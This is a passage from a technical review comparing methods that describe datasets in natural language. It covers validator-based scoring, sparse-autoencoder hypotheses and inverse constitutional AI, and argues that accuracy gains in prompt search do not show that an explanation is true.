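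The models in the original iPrompt experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Current models can easily add numbers and name capitals, so an executor's inability to do such tasks would no longer limit recovery. But a stronger executor may depend less on the prompt because it can guess the task from the input alone, and its scores may then separate true descriptions from false ones less clearly. Without any prompt, GPT-3 already solved 28.4% of the mathematics examples, compared with 16.3% for GPT-J.

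## What do other methods for explaining data in words optimise?

To score a sentence proposed as an explanation, a program can ask a validator (a person or model) whether the sentence holds for individual examples. The score then depends on these judgements rather than on how well a model performs the task.

### Scoring a description by how often it holds

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, took two collections of texts, D₀ and D₁, and searched for a short description that fits D₁ better. For a description s, such as "is longer in sentence length", let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people consider text x₁ more s than text x₀, and 0 otherwise. The score is

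CA(s) = average of h(x₁, x₀) over random pairs, with x₁ from D₁ and x₀ from D₀

CA stands for classification accuracy, since the description serves to guess which text in a pair came from D₁. Asking people about every pair is expensive, so a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, UnifiedQA, stands in for them. It reads the two texts and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Let V be 1 if it answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The program asks twice, swapping the texts, and computes

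estimate of h = ½ × [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

The estimate is 1 if the validator answers yes only when x₁ comes first, and 0 if it answers yes only when x₀ comes first. If it gives the same answer for both orders, the estimate is ½, the expected score from guessing.

The search has a single round:

1. A classifier learns to tell the two collections apart. Most of the proposer's prompts draw on the texts that it classifies most confidently, because these show the difference best.
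2. GPT-3 reads five texts from each collection and completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different texts gives 60 descriptions.
3. The validator scores each description on 400 random pairs, and the program returns the best five.

Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 302 descriptions, each with texts that crowdworkers had checked against it. They then ran the system on 54 classification datasets that already had descriptions written by people. They rated how close the best of the five descriptions came to a human one, without knowing which version had produced which output. The figures in the table are numbers of datasets.

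| Version | Same meaning | Close | Correlated but different | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175-billion-parameter proposer, fine-tuned, with validator | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 13-billion-parameter proposer, fine-tuned, with validator | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| The same proposer without fine-tuning, with validator | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| The same proposer without fine-tuning or validator | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |

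The abstract counts the first two columns as successes and reports a rise from 7% to 61% and then to 76%. Adding only the validator raises the rate from 7% to 31%, and fine-tuning and a larger proposer account for the rest. If only descriptions with the same meaning as a human description count as successes, the best version's rate is 57%, and a user would still have to pick the right description out of five.

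On datasets of this kind, iPrompt returned prompts like "tweet mentions yes", which probably scored well because they made the answer words more likely. Such a description would be equally untrue of both collections, so its score from a validator would be about ½.

In one case the system's description was better than the human one. Researchers had been using a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described one class as quotes from film reviews and the other as plot summaries. The score only suggested this description, but Zhong and colleagues confirmed it when they reread the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its creators had collected the sentences from those two sources.

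### Adding the user's question

A difference between two collections can be real and still be of no use to the person asking. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore gave the system a goal as well as the texts, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They call this task D5. Its validator judges one text at a time. If T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x, the validity of h is

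V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The difference was about 16 percentage points (V = 0.16).

Suppose the goal is to learn how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones. The description "achieves higher scores" has high validity by definition, but it doesn't describe style. Evaluators therefore also rate each description's relevance as 2, 1 or 0. Here, "write in first person" would get 2, "use the word 'I'" 1, and "argue for abortion" 0.

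The search maximises V, which does not measure relevance to the goal. The goal appears in the proposer's prompt, and the program then keeps any of the 60 candidates whose difference between the collections passes a strict significance test. To test whether the goal helps, Zhong and colleagues made 300 problems in which the collections differ in two ways. For example, one collection might be in English and mostly about sport, and the other in French and mostly about art, with a goal that asks about topic. The language difference holds for every text, while the topic difference may hold for as few as 60%, so a system that only maximised V would describe the language instead of the topic. The table shows how often another language model judged the system's description equivalent to the right answer.

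| Proposer | Goal and validator (%) | Validator only (%) | Goal only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Both parts helped, though the best version still failed on nearly three-quarters of the problems. On realistic problems, the evaluators gave the top relevance rating to 79% of the candidates text-davinci-003 proposed with the goal, compared with 52% without it.

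The system produced 3,296 descriptions for the 675 problems in the realistic collection. Zhong and colleagues picked 21 of the descriptions and paid crowdworkers to judge them on texts that the system had not used. Thirteen passed a test designed so that fewer than 10% of the accepted descriptions should be false. The researchers chose the 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so the result doesn't show how many of the 3,296 are valid.

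The validator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the crowdworkers' scores, but they were too high. The validator's score for the legroom description was 0.38, compared with 0.16 from the crowdworkers, and its scores were also higher for the other four descriptions the main text reports in detail. Part of the gap may come from selection, because the system scored its candidates on the same half of the data it had used to propose them.

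### What a validator shuts out and what it lets through

Unlike an executor, a validator has to judge whether a string is true of a text. The string "lantern && ofof Tuesday" is true of no film review, positive or negative, so V should be about zero. Advice such as "Take a deep breath" also fails, because it is neither true nor false of a text.

This protection depends on the validator treating the string as a claim. If the validator is a neural network, a token-level search like AutoPrompt's could probably find gibberish that makes it answer yes more often for one collection than for another. Neither study tested this, and both took their candidates from a language model, which would rarely propose such strings.

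A validator also accepts true sentences that don't explain the data. Some describe something that only correlates with the real difference, such as Zhong and colleagues' example of "people needs shelter" for a class of messages about an earthquake. Others describe how the dataset was assembled. Zhong and colleagues' system reported that the spam messages in one dataset had more hyperlinks, which is true of that dataset but a poor definition of spam. The finding was still useful, because a classifier trained on the dataset labelled ten ordinary research messages as spam when they contained links and as non-spam when the links were removed.

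The validator can also be wrong, and even an accurate one measures only a correlation. UnifiedQA could not reliably detect hyperlinks, and the finding about them is due mostly to the larger proposer. People make errors too. In the D5 study, descriptions of happy moments written by women mentioned children or family more often than those written by men, but Zhong and colleagues warn that crowdworkers who associate women with family might see such mentions where there are none.

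### Sentences as parameters of a statistical model

D5 scores each description separately, but a dataset may need several that work together. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, built statistical models in which sentences replace some of the numerical parameters. Each sentence is a predicate, such as "is sports-related", and a validator assigns it the value 1 for a text if it is true and 0 if it is false. Weights then turn these values into a probability for each text x in the dataset:

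p(x) ∝ exp(w₁ × value of predicate 1 + w₂ × value of predicate 2 + …)

In the paper's example, "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3. The exponent is 3 for a sports text in another language and −5 for an English text on another subject, so the sports text is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable.

The same formula can describe clusters, with one predicate per cluster, or trends, with weights that change over time. A related model classifies texts by their predicates. In every case, the program searches for the predicates and weights that make the observed data most probable.

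Words have no gradients, so the program works partly with numbers:

1. It replaces each predicate with a vector and uses the vector's dot product with a text's embedding in place of the 0 or 1. It can then improve the vector by gradient descent.
2. It sorts texts by their dot product with the vector, and a language model proposes predicates that would explain the order. The program keeps the five whose values correlate best with the dot products.
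3. It puts the predicate that fits the data best into the model. Then it finds the least useful predicate, replaces it in the same way, and repeats this step for ten rounds.

Because the language model is shown which texts the vector ranks high and low, the resulting sentence describes what the vector does, unlike a translation into the nearest tokens.

On five datasets with known topics, the clusters had an average F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.27 when a language model only proposed predicates. F1 is 1 when a predicate picks out exactly the same texts as the true topic. The wording improved less, from an average of 0.45 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning as the true topic and 0.5 means a related one.

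These measures differ because two topics can pick out almost the same entries in a dataset. In one set of encyclopedia entries, the true topic was "athlete" and the program returned "sports", with an F1 score of 0.98. The data provided hardly any basis for choosing between the two words, although "sports" would also cover stadiums and tournaments in another dataset.

Zhong and colleagues contrast their aim with that of earlier classifiers built from features described in words. Researchers judged those classifiers by accuracy, which assumes that the model interprets each feature as a person would. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) also treats text as a model's parameters, but there the text is the whole model and a language model executes it to make predictions, so the score again depends on the executor.

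### Numerical features first, words afterwards

Checking every candidate sentence against every text takes a great many model calls. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present HypotheSAEs, which puts features into words only after it has selected them. Suppose the question is which features of a headline predict how many people click on it:

1. The program turns each headline into an embedding and trains a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that must reconstruct each embedding from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Features learned in this way often correspond to recognisable concepts. The click data play no part yet.
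2. A regression predicts clicks from the features. A penalty sets most of its coefficients to zero, and the program adjusts the penalty until exactly the desired number of features remain.
3. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o reads ten headlines that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that separates them. It does this three times. A smaller model checks each answer on 200 headlines, and the program keeps the answer that matches the feature best.

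The last step rewards a sentence for matching the feature, whether or not it predicts clicks. Movva and colleagues prove that a close enough match is sufficient. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, ignoring its sign, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(sentence) ≥ S(feature) − [1 − min(recall, precision)] / min(share of texts without the concept, share without the feature)

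Recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. In an invented example, a feature is active in 10% of headlines and S(feature) is 0.30. With a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.85, the fraction is about 0.17, so S(sentence) is at least 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13. If precision falls to 0.70, the fraction rises to about 0.34, and the guarantee is useless because the lower bound is negative.

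On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the method's 60 sentences were significant predictors on new data. The best of three rival methods produced 24. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer.

A hypothesis can predict well but be uninformative, as the restaurant reviews show. HypoGeniC, a rival method that asks a language model for hypotheses and rewards those that predict well, explained 78% of the variance in star ratings, compared with 76% for HypotheSAEs. But one of its most predictive hypotheses was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning, aggressive staff or dishonest business practices, which would be much more informative to a restaurant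 owner.

Movva and colleagues also tested how well methods recover known topics. On a task with five Wikipedia topics, their sentences scored 0.70 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.48 for a standard topic model and 0.30 for the method from *Explaining Datasets in Words*. That method's F1 score was 0.15, compared with 0.64 in its own paper. However, the task was different, since the only label was whether an article belonged to any of the five topics, and Movva and colleagues were comparing the method with their own.

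Because the features exist before the regression, researchers can change how they select them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for other known variables during selection, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs many such hypotheses with formal tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that discovering unknown concepts is the right use for sparse autoencoders, which may be worse than other tools for acting on known ones. For example, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares models' outputs and finds that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models do.

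### Principles behind people's preferences

Companies train chatbots partly on records of which of two responses a person preferred. These records rarely include the reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles, a "constitution", that accounts for the choices. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write the principles and a model uses them to judge responses. The inverse problem is to find

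the constitution c that maximises agreement(original choices, choices that model M makes when given c), with at most n principles in c

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Although the aim is to explain the choices, this is the objective of a prompt optimiser. The constitution is a prompt, M is the executor, and agreement is accuracy. The explanatory aim shows mainly in the limit of n readable principles and in how the algorithm chooses them:

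1. A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs separately. The principle may favour the first response, favour the second, or be irrelevant.
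5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and returns the top n.

The fourth step resembles a validator's work because it gives a principle credit only on pairs where the principle applies. The program uses this credit to select principles one by one, and checks the agreement of the whole constitution at the end.

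Findeis and colleagues first used small synthetic datasets made from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions often came close to these rules, and they raised agreement. The second test used real choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, with 65 pairs for finding the principles and 65 for testing them. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a constitution as with one, so agreement can't show whether those constitutions were any good.

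When the researchers reversed every choice, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, apparently because it could not follow principles so contrary to its training. The principles were equally true of the data whichever model applied them, so the low score reflects the executor. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" and "non-unique" compression of the data, which means that different lists of principles may reproduce the choices equally well.

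Later work relies less on an executor. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. The autoencoder learns 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature, and a second one checks the description against new pairs. After that, a regression estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length fixed.

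This order separates what a dataset can measure from what people prefer. If both responses are always equally formal, people's choices can't show whether they prefer formality. Preferences also conflict between datasets. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, an earlier dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that choices appeared to favour polite responses in two datasets but not in general arena data.

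Movva, Milli and colleagues ran a check that did not depend on predicting choices. They compared the features with notes in which some annotators had explained why they preferred a response. These notes were not used by the method. A language model matched 60.4% of the notes to at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. People may misreport their own reasons, and the features may only correlate with whatever drove the choice. Still, this is more direct evidence about the explanation than a high rate of agreement would be.

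A person's choices alone often don't show which explanation for them is right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked Brown's small classes, but the choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet just as well. The paper's method asks a language model why somebody might choose either option, condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and fits a person's preferences along those dimensions only. This limits the search to explanations built from reasons the language model gives as plausible.

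This restriction made predictions of new choices more accurate in experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 people on films. Participants could also help judge the model's explanation of their choices by viewing the inferred preferences and correcting them, which raised accuracy further.

Limiting explanations to plausible reasons would be a mistake if the choices came from a reward model, a model that scores responses during training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) asks for any feature that a small edit could add or remove, including needless length, formatting and a confident tone. Its instruction is to explain "the reward model's preference, not which response is actually better".

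### Giving up accuracy for surprise

*Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) describes EUREKA, a method that looks for unexpected rules in tables of data, because the most predictive rule may be one that everybody already knows. A language model compares two columns at a time and judges which would be the more interesting predictor. The program ranks the columns by how often the model chose them and fits a simple classifier to the top one. If this doesn't predict well enough, the program adds the next column, and so on. Formally, EUREKA maximises accuracy using only the K most interesting columns.

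In data on whether an office is occupied, the lights predict occupancy with about 99% accuracy, but EUREKA selected humidity, which gave about 85%. For predicting which of two similar papers will receive more citations, standard methods selected the length of the reference list, while EUREKA selected whether the title contains a colon. That rule was right only 52% of the time. With 17,000 test cases, a two-point lead over chance is more than five standard errors, so the tendency is real in these data, though nearly useless for prediction.

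Sato does not aim for truth either, writing that faithfulness "should not be regarded as an absolute objective" and counting even coincidences as worthwhile finds, such as the well-known correlation between Nicolas Cage's films and drownings in swimming pools. The ranking of columns depends only on the language model's judgements of how interesting they are, and columns that look useless tend to rank high because it would be surprising if they worked.

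### Aims and scores compared

The table sets each method's aim beside what it maximises.

| Method | Aim | Score | Judge | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (2022) | Describe how two collections differ | How often the description identifies the text from D₁ | UnifiedQA, in place of people | One short description of individual texts |
| D5, Zhong and colleagues (2023) | Answer a user's question about the difference | Difference in how often the description holds | Flan-T5, with people checking a selection | Goal given to the proposer; significance test |
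| *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong and colleagues (2024) | Summarise a dataset in a readable model | Probability of the observed data | Flan-T5 | Fixed number of predicates |
| HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues (2025) | Find concepts that predict an outcome | Prediction by the features, then each sentence's match with its feature | GPT-4o mini | Fixed number of sparse features |
| Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues | Explain people's choices | Agreement with the choices | A model that follows the principles | At most n principles |
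| *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues | Explain people's choices | Reconstruction of response differences, then prediction of choices | GPT-5 mini | 32 sparse features; length held fixed |
| *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz and colleagues | Infer preferences that people can correct | Fit to the choices and corrections | A language model and the participants | 10 or 15 named dimensions |
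| EUREKA, Sato | Find surprising rules | Accuracy | GPT-5 nano, for interestingness | Only the K most interesting columns |

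## Why does a gain in accuracy not show that an explanation is correct?

In iPrompt, APE and Inverse Constitutional AI, the score measures what a text makes an executor do, but whether a sentence is a correct explanation depends on the data alone. Getting from a high score to a correct explanation takes an argument in four steps:

1. The sentence raises the executor's accuracy.
2. The executor acts on what the sentence means.
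3. No false or empty sentence would raise accuracy as much.
4. Therefore the sentence is probably true of the data.

The search shows only that the sentence raises accuracy when used as a prompt. If the model given the prompt doesn't act on the sentence's meaning, the sentence may work as AutoPrompt's unreadable strings do, for reasons that have little to do with how a person reads it. A model that does act on the meaning might do just as well with a false sentence, or with one that makes no claim about the data, such as "Take a deep breath".

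### Does the executor act on the meaning?

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with more than 30 handwritten templates. Their models read two texts and had to answer yes or no to whether the second follows from the first, a task known as natural language inference. Only the wording around the texts changed:

- Instructive templates asked a suitable question, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second text.
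- Moderately misleading templates asked about something related, such as whether the second text paraphrases the first.
- Extremely misleading templates asked about something else, such as whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated sentence, for example one about boiling bonito flakes for too long.
- Null templates added no words.

In most of the experiments, the models first received between 4 and 256 solved examples. None of the eight models, which ranged from 235 million to 175 billion parameters, did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. The wording still affected them, since seven of the eight did significantly worse with null templates and six did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading template.

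The results without solved examples matter more for prompt search, because a model can learn the task from examples under almost any template. iPrompt's recovery also fell sharply when its executor was given examples. Without them, most of the models barely beat chance. The exceptions were the T0 models, which had instruction training. The table shows where the T0 models did significantly better with instructive templates than with the others.

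| Model | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion parameters | No | No | No | Yes |
| T0, 11 billion parameters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T0++, 11 billion parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

T0++ is the same size as the larger T0 but was trained on more datasets, and comparing the two suggests that instruction training makes a model more sensitive to meaning. The evidence is mixed, though, because with 16 solved examples the larger T0 distinguished fewer kinds of template than a model of the same size without instruction training.

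These tests compare averages over many templates, while a search returns the single string with the best score. One exception is therefore enough to make the search return a wrong explanation, and Webson and Pavlick found several. T0++ scored 78% with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the texts are grammatical, so a model that answered this question would say yes every time and score 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% with a remark that inflections are annoying and that it is lucky Middle English dropped most of them.

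Some templates ask whether the second text paraphrases the first. One of the researchers labelled 30 training pairs by hand and found that the second text followed from the first in 17 but paraphrased it in only one. A model that answered the paraphrase question literally would be right on that pair and on the 13 where the second text does not follow, or 14 out of 30. Yet without examples, both sizes of T0 did about as well with moderately misleading templates like these as with instructive ones.

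The answer words mattered more than the templates. After 32 examples, ALBERT, the smallest model, was 22 points more accurate when "yes" meant that the second text follows from the first than when "no" meant this. The smaller T0 learned much faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the" and used "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction that used "cat" and "dog". A score can therefore depend heavily on a choice unrelated to the description being tested.

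These models are now old. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five instruction-trained Qwen3.5 models on instructions that contradict the usual task. For Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, they told the models in one instruction to give the sentiment and in another to give the opposite sentiment. For RACE-M, a reading test for middle-school students, they told the models in one instruction to choose the correct option and in another to choose an incorrect one. They scored every answer against the original labels and averaged the scores over three wordings of each instruction.

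If these instructions were candidate explanations, the contrary ones would describe the data incorrectly, and an executor that follows the meaning of instructions should give them very low scores. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Reviews: sentiment | Reviews: opposite sentiment | RACE-M: correct option | RACE-M: incorrect option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 82.5 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
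| 2 billion | 84.6 | 75.3 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| 4 billion | 89.1 | 37.9 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| 9 billion | 90.4 | 48.7 | 92.8 | 24.6 |
| 27 billion | 92.0 | 14.0 | 95.0 | 4.3 |

With the smallest model as executor, a search would rank the false instruction for the reviews slightly above the true one. The false instruction also scored higher on the two other sentiment datasets. With the largest model, the true instruction scores 78 points higher than the false one on the reviews and 91 points higher on the reading test.

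The wording of an instruction can matter more than its meaning. Farajidizaji and Raina also measured how often a model still gives the usual answer when the instruction is changed, counting only examples that it gets right under the usual instruction. They tested the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news with three wordings of an instruction to give the opposite sentiment. The average was 57%, but the standard deviation across the wordings was 47 points, so the model must have followed some wordings and largely ignored others. Larger models did not always follow the changed instruction more often. When told to double the answers to arithmetic problems, the largest model gave the undoubled answer to 18% of those it could solve, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

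It is now reasonable to assume that a large instruction-trained model usually acts on a plain description, although the tests cover only one family of models and an instruction to do the opposite is about as explicit as an instruction can be. The assumption was much weaker for iPrompt's GPT-J, which had no instruction training.

### False rules that raise accuracy

An executor that follows instructions will also follow false ones, and a false instruction can raise accuracy by offsetting one of the executor's own faults. The false claim that logic puzzles always have definite answers did this by steering the executor away from a rare answer, "unknown", which improved its accuracy on the common ones. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking".

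Later rounds of the search made the claim more emphatic. An early prompt described the puzzles as "designed to have definitive answers". Two rounds later, the prompt also contained the word "ALWAYS" and a separate statement that the people named in the question always have "determinable truth values".

In a hypothetical set of 100 puzzles, 90 have a definite answer and 10 are undecidable, so the correct answer to those 10 is "unknown". A neutral prompt lets the executor answer "unknown", but the false rule forbids it.

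| Prompt | Definite puzzles right (of 90) | Undecidable puzzles right (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65 | 8 | 73% |
| "Every puzzle has a definite answer" | 77 | 0 | 77% |

With the false rule, the executor fails all 8 of the undecidable puzzles it had been getting right, but it solves 12 others that it used to give up on. A search that maximises accuracy would keep the rule, even though 10 of the 100 puzzles are counterexamples to it.

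More data of the same kind would not help. With 10,000 puzzles in the same proportions, the scores would still be 73% and 77%, and the search would only be more certain of its choice. What matters is the share of undecidable puzzles, u. If the executor's success rate on each kind of puzzle stays the same, the false rule wins when

(1 − u) × (77/90 − 65/90) > u × 8/10

The left side is the accuracy the rule gains on definite puzzles, and the right side is the accuracy it loses on undecidable ones. The two are equal at u = 1/7, so the false rule scores higher when its exceptions, the undecidable puzzles, make up less than about 14% of the total.

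Scoring by log-probability, as iPrompt does, can change the result. Suppose that under the neutral prompt the executor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.72 on each definite puzzle and 0.80 on each undecidable one, and that under the false rule these probabilities are 0.86 and 0.01. The sums of natural logarithms are about −31.8 for the neutral prompt and −59.6 for the false rule, so the neutral prompt now scores higher. But this depends on how closely the executor follows the false rule. If it gave "unknown" a probability of 0.20 on each undecidable puzzle, it would still answer all ten wrongly, but the false rule's sum would be about −29.7, higher than the neutral prompt's.

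### Gains that owe little to the examples

A rise in accuracy after a search on a dataset doesn't show that the prompt has picked up something from the data. Melcer and colleagues tested this by putting wrong answers into the feedback, then measuring accuracy on test questions with the right answers. The wrong answer was the next option in the list for science questions, the right number plus a random whole number between −10 and 10 for arithmetic, and a random answer for logic puzzles. In 12 comparisons, four for each task, wrong feedback never led to a significant loss of accuracy.

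The strength of this evidence depends on the tests' power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. For a large loss, of 0.8 standard deviations, power was 0.79 in each comparison where every new prompt replaced the old one, with 30 runs per setting. Where the program chose among prompts by validation accuracy, there were only five runs and power was 0.12. The probability of detecting at least one such loss among a task's four comparisons was 0.96, but nearly all of that came from the versions without selection. The experiment is good evidence that large losses are not typical in those versions. It gives almost no information about the versions that select by score, which are closer to APE and iPrompt, and it could have missed smaller losses with or without selection.

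Two exceptions suggest where the answers do matter. In an exploratory test on arithmetic, accuracy was lower when the validation answers were wrong as well as the feedback (p = 0.024, against a threshold of 0.025). This makes sense, because scores based on wrong answers can't identify good prompts. On the logic puzzles, in the versions without selection, leaving answers out of the feedback clearly lowered accuracy, although wrong answers had not. Perhaps the optimiser can learn what kind of answer is needed even from a wrong one.

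In another experiment, the search ran for 100 steps on wrong answers, but the resulting prompts did not make the executor reproduce them. For the science questions, the recorded answer was always the option after the right one, and a search that explains data should find such a simple rule. Instead, the optimiser seems to have kept writing general advice, which helps with the real answers whatever the feedback contains. All of these runs used the same executor, and the results varied a good deal from run to run.

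### Prompts with no claim about the data

General advice is at least about answering questions, but Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts whose content is unrelated to the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates at a time, having been told to avoid the task's subject and any mention of being correct or precise. Many of the suggested themes were deliberately strange, such as sealed chambers, silent rites and a night watchman's log. A filter then removed candidates with forbidden words, which for mathematics included "number", "calculate" and "proof". The program kept the five candidates that produced the highest accuracy, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds.

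With Qwen3.5 27B, the resulting prompts, which are unrelated to the tasks, averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks. Prompts from PromptWizard, an optimiser whose prompts are about the task, averaged 68.0%, and the best of seven standard reasoning prompts averaged 60.1%. The unrelated prompts beat PromptWizard's by about three points on two of three smaller models and were level with them on the third. Batorski and colleagues also used a model's internal representations to compare the unrelated prompts with descriptions of the tasks, and found that the prompts were hardly more similar to the descriptions than random unrelated text was.

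They then searched for one prompt to use on all seven benchmarks. With the 27-billion-parameter model, it averaged 73.3%, as good as using a separate prompt for each benchmark. Because the same prompt works equally well for school mathematics, medical exams and murder mysteries, it can't be describing what is particular to any of them.

Part of the gain probably came from formatting. Every unrelated prompt told the model to answer the question and to end with a line in a fixed format. The standard prompts also scored surprisingly low, between 18% and 34% on a set of competition mathematics problems, which suggests that the scoring program couldn't read some of the answers. Formatting doesn't explain all of the gain, because a prompt with only the format rule scored close to chance when the smallest model was tested on murder mysteries. But even if formatting did explain all of it, text that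 made no claim about the data would still have outscored text that addressed the task, and a search would have returned it.

Prompts made mostly of meaningless tokens, with a few English words of instruction and the format rule, did about as well as the readable unrelated prompts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% with the mostly meaningless prompts and 54.4% with the readable ones. So a model can act on the meaning of an instruction, nearly always giving the opposite sentiment when told to, and still gain accuracy from text with almost no meaning.

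### True descriptions that score badly

A low score does not show that an explanation is false, either. Singh and colleagues ran iPrompt and AutoPrompt on four sentiment datasets, three of film reviews and one of financial news (Financial Phrasebank), and compared the resulting prompts with ones written by people. The searches used GPT-J, and the researchers then tested the same prompts on an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

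| Dataset | Executor | No prompt | Written by people | AutoPrompt | iPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | GPT-J | 47.5 | 27.0 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| | GPT-3 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 28.2 | 57.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-J | 59.2 | 58.9 | 73.0 | 84.8 |
| | GPT-3 | 54.8 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 77.4 |
| SST-2 | GPT-J | 60.9 | 58.4 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| | GPT-3 | 58.4 | 90.5 | 61.8 | 82.4 |
| IMDB | GPT-J | 58.6 | 66.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
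| | GPT-3 | 66.2 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 86.6 |

The human prompts were questions such as "What is the sentiment expressed in this text?", which correctly identifies what the labels record. Yet GPT-J scored far lower with them than with the strings from either search on all four datasets. On three, it also scored lower with them than with no prompt, though only the 20-point gap for financial news is clearly more than noise.

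iPrompt's best string for SST-2 was "It is clear from the sentence that all three actors have something". For IMDB it was "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my". Both are fluent, but the first is false of almost every review and the second makes no claim about the labels. Singh and colleagues observe that on these datasets iPrompt often writes something that resembles an example from the data. Like FluentPrompt's string about Kubrick, such text has the right topic, and it may also lead naturally to a word of judgement.

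The comparison is unfair to the human prompts. The searches chose their strings for GPT-J by their scores on training data, while the figures for the human prompts are averages over several that nobody had selected in this way. The researchers also had to adapt the human prompts to a template in which the prompt follows the review. A true description has much the same disadvantages in any search, because it is compared with strings selected for one model and one template, and it receives no extra score for being true.

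On SST-2, changing the executor from GPT-J to GPT-3 raised the accuracy of the human prompts from 58.4% to 90.5%, and they overtook iPrompt's. The prompts were equally true of the reviews in both cases, so the 32-point gain reflects GPT-3's greater ability to use them. An analyst who used GPT-J to test the hypothesis that the labels record sentiment would have rejected it. On financial news and IMDB, however, iPrompt's prompts stayed ahead even with GPT-3, so the true description doesn't always get the highest accuracy with a better executor.

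### Sentences that name a correlate

A search that considers only claims about the data can still return the wrong explanation, even if the executor follows each sentence exactly. This can happen when a sentence describes something that is only correlated with the real pattern.

One of the moderately misleading templates in Webson and Pavlick asks whether the second text contains many similar words. A text that follows from another often repeats much of its wording, so a model given this question can get the right answer by comparing words instead of judging whether one text follows from the other. Researchers built the HANS dataset to detect models that rely on such shortcuts.

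Suppose we have 100 pairs of texts, and the second text follows from the first in 50 of them. The two texts share many words in 45 of those 50 pairs and in 10 of the other 50. An executor told to answer yes when the texts share many words is right on 85 pairs: the 45 where the second text follows and they share many words, and the 40 where it doesn't follow and they don't. An executor told to judge whether the second text follows from the first has to reason and makes some mistakes, so it gets 80 right. A search for the most accurate prompt therefore returns the one about shared words.

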